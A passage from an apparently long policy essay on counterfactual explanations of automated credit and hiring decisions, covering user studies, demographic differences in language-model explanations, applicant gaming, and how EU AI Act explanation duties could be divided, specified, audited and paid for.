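| Semesters needed when the suggested courses fitted the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters needed when they didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 2.36 |

One counterfactual was no better than the list at getting students accepted. When the courses it suggested were available only late in the year, most people followed it anyway and missed a quicker route. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 points, but people could still miss a quicker route if neither suited the timetable. The semester averages count only successful plans, so they make the lists look better than they were for a student who mostly cared about getting in. About three quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals, even in the experiment where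 counterfactuals did not improve acceptance.

The employer's rule was also additive, so every extra star brought a student closer to acceptance. A ranked list would probably do worse under rules like those for public housing, where extra effort on one problem can't make up for another.

Evidence on understanding is mixed too. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted an AI system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations. In another, judges first misinterpreted counterfactuals about defendants and then ignored them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications with help from AI, and counterfactuals generally lowered their understanding of the information on the screen. These participants were making decisions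 about others, so applicants reading about their own case might do better. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which only 21 per cent of studies had tested their counterfactual method on users.

The case that counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions rests more on examples than on experiments. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the refusal letter gives the ratio she needed, she can see that hers is already lower and that the bank has made a mistake. A letter that only listed "debt" as a reason might not have revealed this. As with our applicant's missed payment, though, this works only if the bank happens to send the right counterfactual.

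Independent reasons can also hide discrimination. Suppose a landlord's system rejects everyone from a certain ethnic group and everyone with a low income. If a tester changed only the ethnicity of a low-income applicant from that group, the system would still reject the applicant. To detect the discrimination, the tester would have to raise the income first and then change the ethnicity.

### Unequal explanations

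People whose cases have the same facts and the same decision may get explanations of different quality. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical care, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in signs of the person's gender, race, age or religion, such as the name. The prompt fixed the decision, and the models had to explain it.

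The two explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. This is weak evidence of bias, because the study reports no comparison between two names from the same group, which might also have produced different texts. The direction of the differences is more informative. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims averaged 14 words shorter than those for Christians and contained about 1.5 fewer distinct points. But the religious comparison covers only 40 pairs from eight scenarios, and with 25 comparisons of this kind, about one would look significant by chance. Differences by race were small and not significant.

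If the finding about religion holds up, it could affect recourse, since an explanation with fewer points is more likely to leave out one of several independent reasons. But longer explanations aren't necessarily better, and no human rated these. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length. A lender could avoid the problem by using a program to work out the reasons and counterfactuals and putting them into a standard letter.

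### Improving the score but not the situation

Advice can help someone get a loan without making them more able to repay it. Upadhyay and colleagues mention an applicant who can't work more because of childcare. This person might instead use less of their credit limit by paying for some things with a debit card. That is sensible advice for someone who needs a loan, but they would be spending the same money on the same things, so their ability to repay wouldn't improve.

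Such a change counts as a success under recourse validity. This is reasonable for public housing, where the rules define who is eligible and a family that really sells its home meets the requirement not to own one. But a credit score is supposed to predict repayment, so a change that affects only the score makes the prediction less accurate. The lender may call this gaming, although the applicant has done nothing dishonest and the fault may lie in the lender's choice of inputs.

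Institutions that fear gaming have a reason to reveal as little as possible, which most hurts people with several independent problems. Arunkumar thinks the right balance depends on the setting. Listing every reason a computer system denied access could help an attacker. But an applicant for benefits who fixes only one of three problems loses time and money before the next refusal, so Arunkumar recommends that agencies name every reason or at least say there is more than one.

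Free text is especially easy to game. If our bank has a language model grade job stability from an employer's letter, an applicant who learns that a better grade would have been enough can ask the employer for warmer wording. The job stays the same, and the bank can't verify the wording as it could a salary. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people find it easier to adapt strategically, which could increase inequality over time. A counterfactual about a fact the bank can check, such as whether the contract is permanent, gives privileged applicants less of an advantage.

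## Who would owe the explanation and what a workable duty would specify

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's recruitment software to screen applications for a bookkeeping job. The software sends each application to another company's frontier model, which returns a score out of 100. A recruiter can overrule the scores but normally interviews only people who scored at least 60. An applicant who scored 58 asks what would have had to be different for them to get an interview. The employer, the software vendor and the model developer all had a part in the decision, and none of them can easily answer alone.

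| Company | What it controls | What the AI Act makes it hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The application, the cut-off and the final decision | An explanation to the applicant, on request |
| Software company | The instructions to the model, the form of answer and the choice of model | Instructions for use, to the employer |
| Model developer | The model, its versions and its own logs | Documentation of the model, plus whatever its contract with the software company specifies |

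The AI Act treats the employer as the deployer, the software company as the provider of a high-risk system, and the developer as the provider of a general-purpose model. Articles 13 and 25, which cover the software company's role, are among the rules postponed to December 2027, but Article 53, which covers the developer's documentation, is not.

### What the employer can get from its suppliers

The applicant's claim under Article 86 is normally against the employer. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025) is a manual for businesses that Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center. It concludes that a credit agency that sells scores to phone companies would probably owe an explanation itself, because a score can be a decision that prepares the main one. By the same reasoning, a recruitment firm that screens applicants and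 sells the scores might owe one too. If the employer's recruiter hardly ever overrules the score, the GDPR may also apply, and the manual advises companies to answer under both laws when in doubt.

To explain the score, the employer depends on the software company's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what those instructions must cover, including the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks, planned changes and, "where relevant", ways to collect and store logs. It also lists, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A software company whose system has no such ability could argue that this item doesn't apply. Nothing on the list requires the company to let the employer change an application and rerun it.

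The European Parliament's draft of Article 86 was more closely connected to these instructions. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) recount in *Enlightenment 4.0*, the report behind the Austrian manual, that the draft expressly tied the explanation to Article 13 and also covered the input data. The final text mentions neither. They argue that the connection remains in practice, because an employer can't explain a system whose output it can't interpret.

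Article 25 requires the software company and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply with the Act. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, expressly covers suppliers of AI models. But the employer, not the software company, owes the applicant an explanation. A developer could therefore refuse to keep an old version of its model for reruns by arguing that the software company doesn't need it to comply.

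*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) supports the principle that a supplier must meet a request only if it serves a specific obligation of the company that asks. The software company could reply that it needs reruns to make its output interpretable under Article 13. Schnurr works out what suppliers might have to share for several other articles but leaves Article 13 for later, so this question remains open. Companies that reach a model through an interface also typically can't see the developer's logs. If the software company gets the model through a cloud company, it may not even have a contract with the developer.

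If an employer instead pastes applications into a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's provider must then give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer to meet all its duties without that help.

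The documentation that Article 53 requires doesn't fill the gap. The minimum contents in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, number of parameters, maximum input size and type of training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits them to keeping the documentation up to date and providing relevant information to companies that build on the model. According to The Decoder, the form they fill in includes the model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. The code does not appear to cover explanations of individual outputs.

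### A model without a decision

The developer knows most about the model, which is a reason to put the whole duty on it, but a rejection also depends on the employer's cut-off. Suppose a second employer uses the same software for a similar job, with a cut-off of 55. The model gives the same applicant 58 again, but this time the applicant is invited to an interview.

A counterfactual needs an input, a decision function and a better outcome that the person could have had. The developer supplies only part of the decision function. Until someone uses the model for a decision, there is no application or outcome to change. The developer could publish general findings, for example that its model tends to score longer CVs higher. Auditors would find these useful, but our applicant couldn't use them to find out what was missing.

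The developer can still owe the other companies practical help. It can give each version of the model a permanent name, keep that version available for reruns, warn customers before withdrawing it, and disclose when a different model answered a request. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the employer can keep its own copy. Article 53 exempts many such models from the documentation rules, but a copy is more useful than the documentation for this purpose.

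### Eight things to specify

A regulator could write a duty that companies can meet and outsiders can check. For each explanation, the company that made the decision would have to do the following:

1. Name the decision and the better outcome. Our employer would say whether it is explaining the score below 60 or the recruiter's choice.
2. Use a published list of inputs that may vary, including characteristics such as age.
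3. State which changes it tried. If it calls one of them the smallest, it also states how it measured distance.
4. Keep the model version, instructions and settings, or have a supplier keep them, for as long as the person can complain.
5. State how many times it ran each version of the file, and what share of runs counts as success.
6. Measure how often its explanations fail when somebody reruns them, and publish the figure.
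7. State how long it will honour its advice, and on what conditions.
8. Say so if none of the changes it tried would have helped.

The third and eighth items can conflict when an applicant has several independent problems. A company that changed only one input at a time may say that no single change would have worked, but it may not claim that nothing would have helped.

The fifth and sixth items also affect each other. Suppose a change passes if it reaches the cut-off in at least half of 100 runs. A change whose true success rate is 52 per cent will fail about three times in ten, while one at 65 per cent will almost never fail. A company that has to publish its failure rate therefore has a reason to report only changes that succeed in well over half of runs.

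### The duty applied to three systems

The table applies these requirements to our bank's three-term score, to a language model that extracts facts for a published rule, and to the model that scores whole applications.

| Requirement | Linear credit score | Language model fills in fields, published rule decides | Language model judges the whole application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Loan refused | Loan refused, with the extracted facts enclosed | Score below the cut-off |
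| Inputs | Income, missed payments, time in the job | The extracted facts | A registered list of facts, plus any change the applicant asks about |
| Changes | Every permitted combination | Every permitted combination | Only the edits actually tested |
| Records | The rule and the cut-off | The rule, the documents and the extracted facts | Exact model, instructions, settings and application |
| Runs | One | One for the rule, more if somebody disputes a fact | For example, 100 for each version |
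| Error rate | Zero, apart from software faults | Share of facts that careful readers would have recorded differently | Share of reported changes that fail on a rerun |
| Honoured advice | Easy to promise | Easy if the person can document the facts | Only if fixed conditions replace the model's judgement |
| No change helps | The bank can prove it | The bank can prove it for the rule | The employer can say only that nothing it tried worked |

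The linear score meets every requirement. The combined system comes close, and its weak point is fact extraction, but the applicant can check the extracted facts. The bank can correct a fact and reapply the rule without the old model version, which it needs only if it wants to investigate why a mistake happened.

The third system can meet only a weaker version of the duty. The employer might write, "If your application had shown a bookkeeping certificate, you would have scored at least 60 in 96 runs out of 100, instead of in 31." This claim is specific, and an outsider with access can check it. But the employer can't say that the certificate was the smallest change, and it can't sensibly promise that an application with one will score 60 next year. A regulator could accept this weaker duty for shortlisting and insist on the full one for loans, where most of the relevant facts fit into a list.

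### What official guidance asks for

The Austrian manual's model letter for Article 86 instead has fields for the data, the main criteria and their weights, the way the system processed them, the output and the effect on the person. The company also rates the AI system's influence on the decision as high, medium or low. The letter has no field for what would have changed the outcome. The nearest suggestion is in the manual's GDPR chapter, which recommends comparing fictitious policyholders to show that more dangerous behaviour leads to higher premiums.

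Hospes and colleagues discuss the EU court's suggestion of counterfactuals but think they may be insufficient in other cases. This is a fair objection to a letter that contains only counterfactuals. Our applicant should also learn that a recruiter could have overruled the score, and whether the recruiter considered doing so. The model letter would cover both.

However, some of its fields are hard to fill in truthfully for a language model. The linear score has weights that the bank can copy into the letter. A model that judges a whole application has no comparable list, so the employer would need an approximation or the model's own account. A statement that "professional experience" had a high weight would be hard to disprove. The claim about the certificate is much easier to test. A good letter would use the manual's fields to describe the procedure and the people involved, and tested changes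 to explain the model's part.

The manual is also only advice, predates the 2026 amendments, and warns that courts may not adopt its recommendations. The European Commission does not seem to have issued the guidelines on Article 86 that BEUC asked for. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) deal with Article 50, which includes duties such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The draft guidelines described in Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* are about which systems count as high-risk. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists more guidelines planned for 2026, including some on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which could cover Article 86. A technical standard could settle details such as the number of runs, but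 standards for high-risk systems have been late.

### Testing compliance with varied cases

A regulator could check the published failure rate by choosing 300 explanations at random from the employer's records. For each one, it would run the original application and the altered one 100 times on the retained system. If the employer correctly reports that 2 per cent of its explanations fail, the regulator will find more than ten failures only about 4 per cent of the time. If the real rate is 5 per cent, it will find that many nearly 90 per cent of the time.

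Such a test covers only the changes the employer chose to report. The regulator should add its own, such as changing a graduation year or removing a career break. It could also plant cases to which it knows one answer, which is a useful way to test searches of free text. For example, it could take an application that scores well above 60, remove the bookkeeping certificate so that the score reliably falls below 60, and ask the employer for an explanation. The employer may truthfully name another change that would have worked. But if it says nothing would have helped, the regulator knows this is false, because restoring the certificate would have been enough.

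The regulator could make sure that it is testing the system the employer uses by sending invented applications through the ordinary form, but each would produce only one run. The regulator would need about 40 copies of each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, and even a busy recruiter would notice 80 nearly identical applications from bookkeepers. It would be easier to rerun a sample of real applications and compare the results with the scores on record.

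The regulator would need clear powers to do any of this. Article 25 gives technical access to companies further down the chain. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show sensitive material to authorities or trusted third parties instead of their customers, but finds no separate legal basis for this in the rule on supplier agreements. According to the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, the AI Act contains no direct penalty for breaking Article 86, although companies that fail to tell people about the use of a high-risk system can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. BEUC wants people to request an explanation and then complain to the authority if the explanation suggests a breach. Those complaints could help the regulator decide which employers to test.

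### Who would pay

The 60,000 model runs in the random check would cost about $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol, on the assumptions used earlier for searches. Human review would cost more, because checking that 300 altered applications make sense would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

The software company is best placed to build the testing function, because it can do so once for all its customers. If this cost €200,000 and 500 employers used the software, each employer's share would be €400. Developers would have to store old versions, but instead of running them all year, they could make each one available for a week every quarter for employers and regulators to run their tests. That schedule would be too slow for applicants who need an answer within the month that the Austrian manual recommends, so employers would still have to test their explanations while the current version was running.

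The manual also recommends that explanations be free, so employers would pay most of these costs through higher software prices. A bank with a three-term rule would pay almost nothing. This would give companies a reason to choose systems that are easy to explain.

Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if their obligations are uncertain or excessive. The think tank that published this warning received support or input for the series from companies including Apple and Microsoft. But the risk is real, since a developer can forbid the use of its model for hiring. Employers could then turn to open-weight models that they can keep themselves, or have people assess whatever a published rule can't. They could still hire bookkeepers, though less conveniently and perhaps less accurately.
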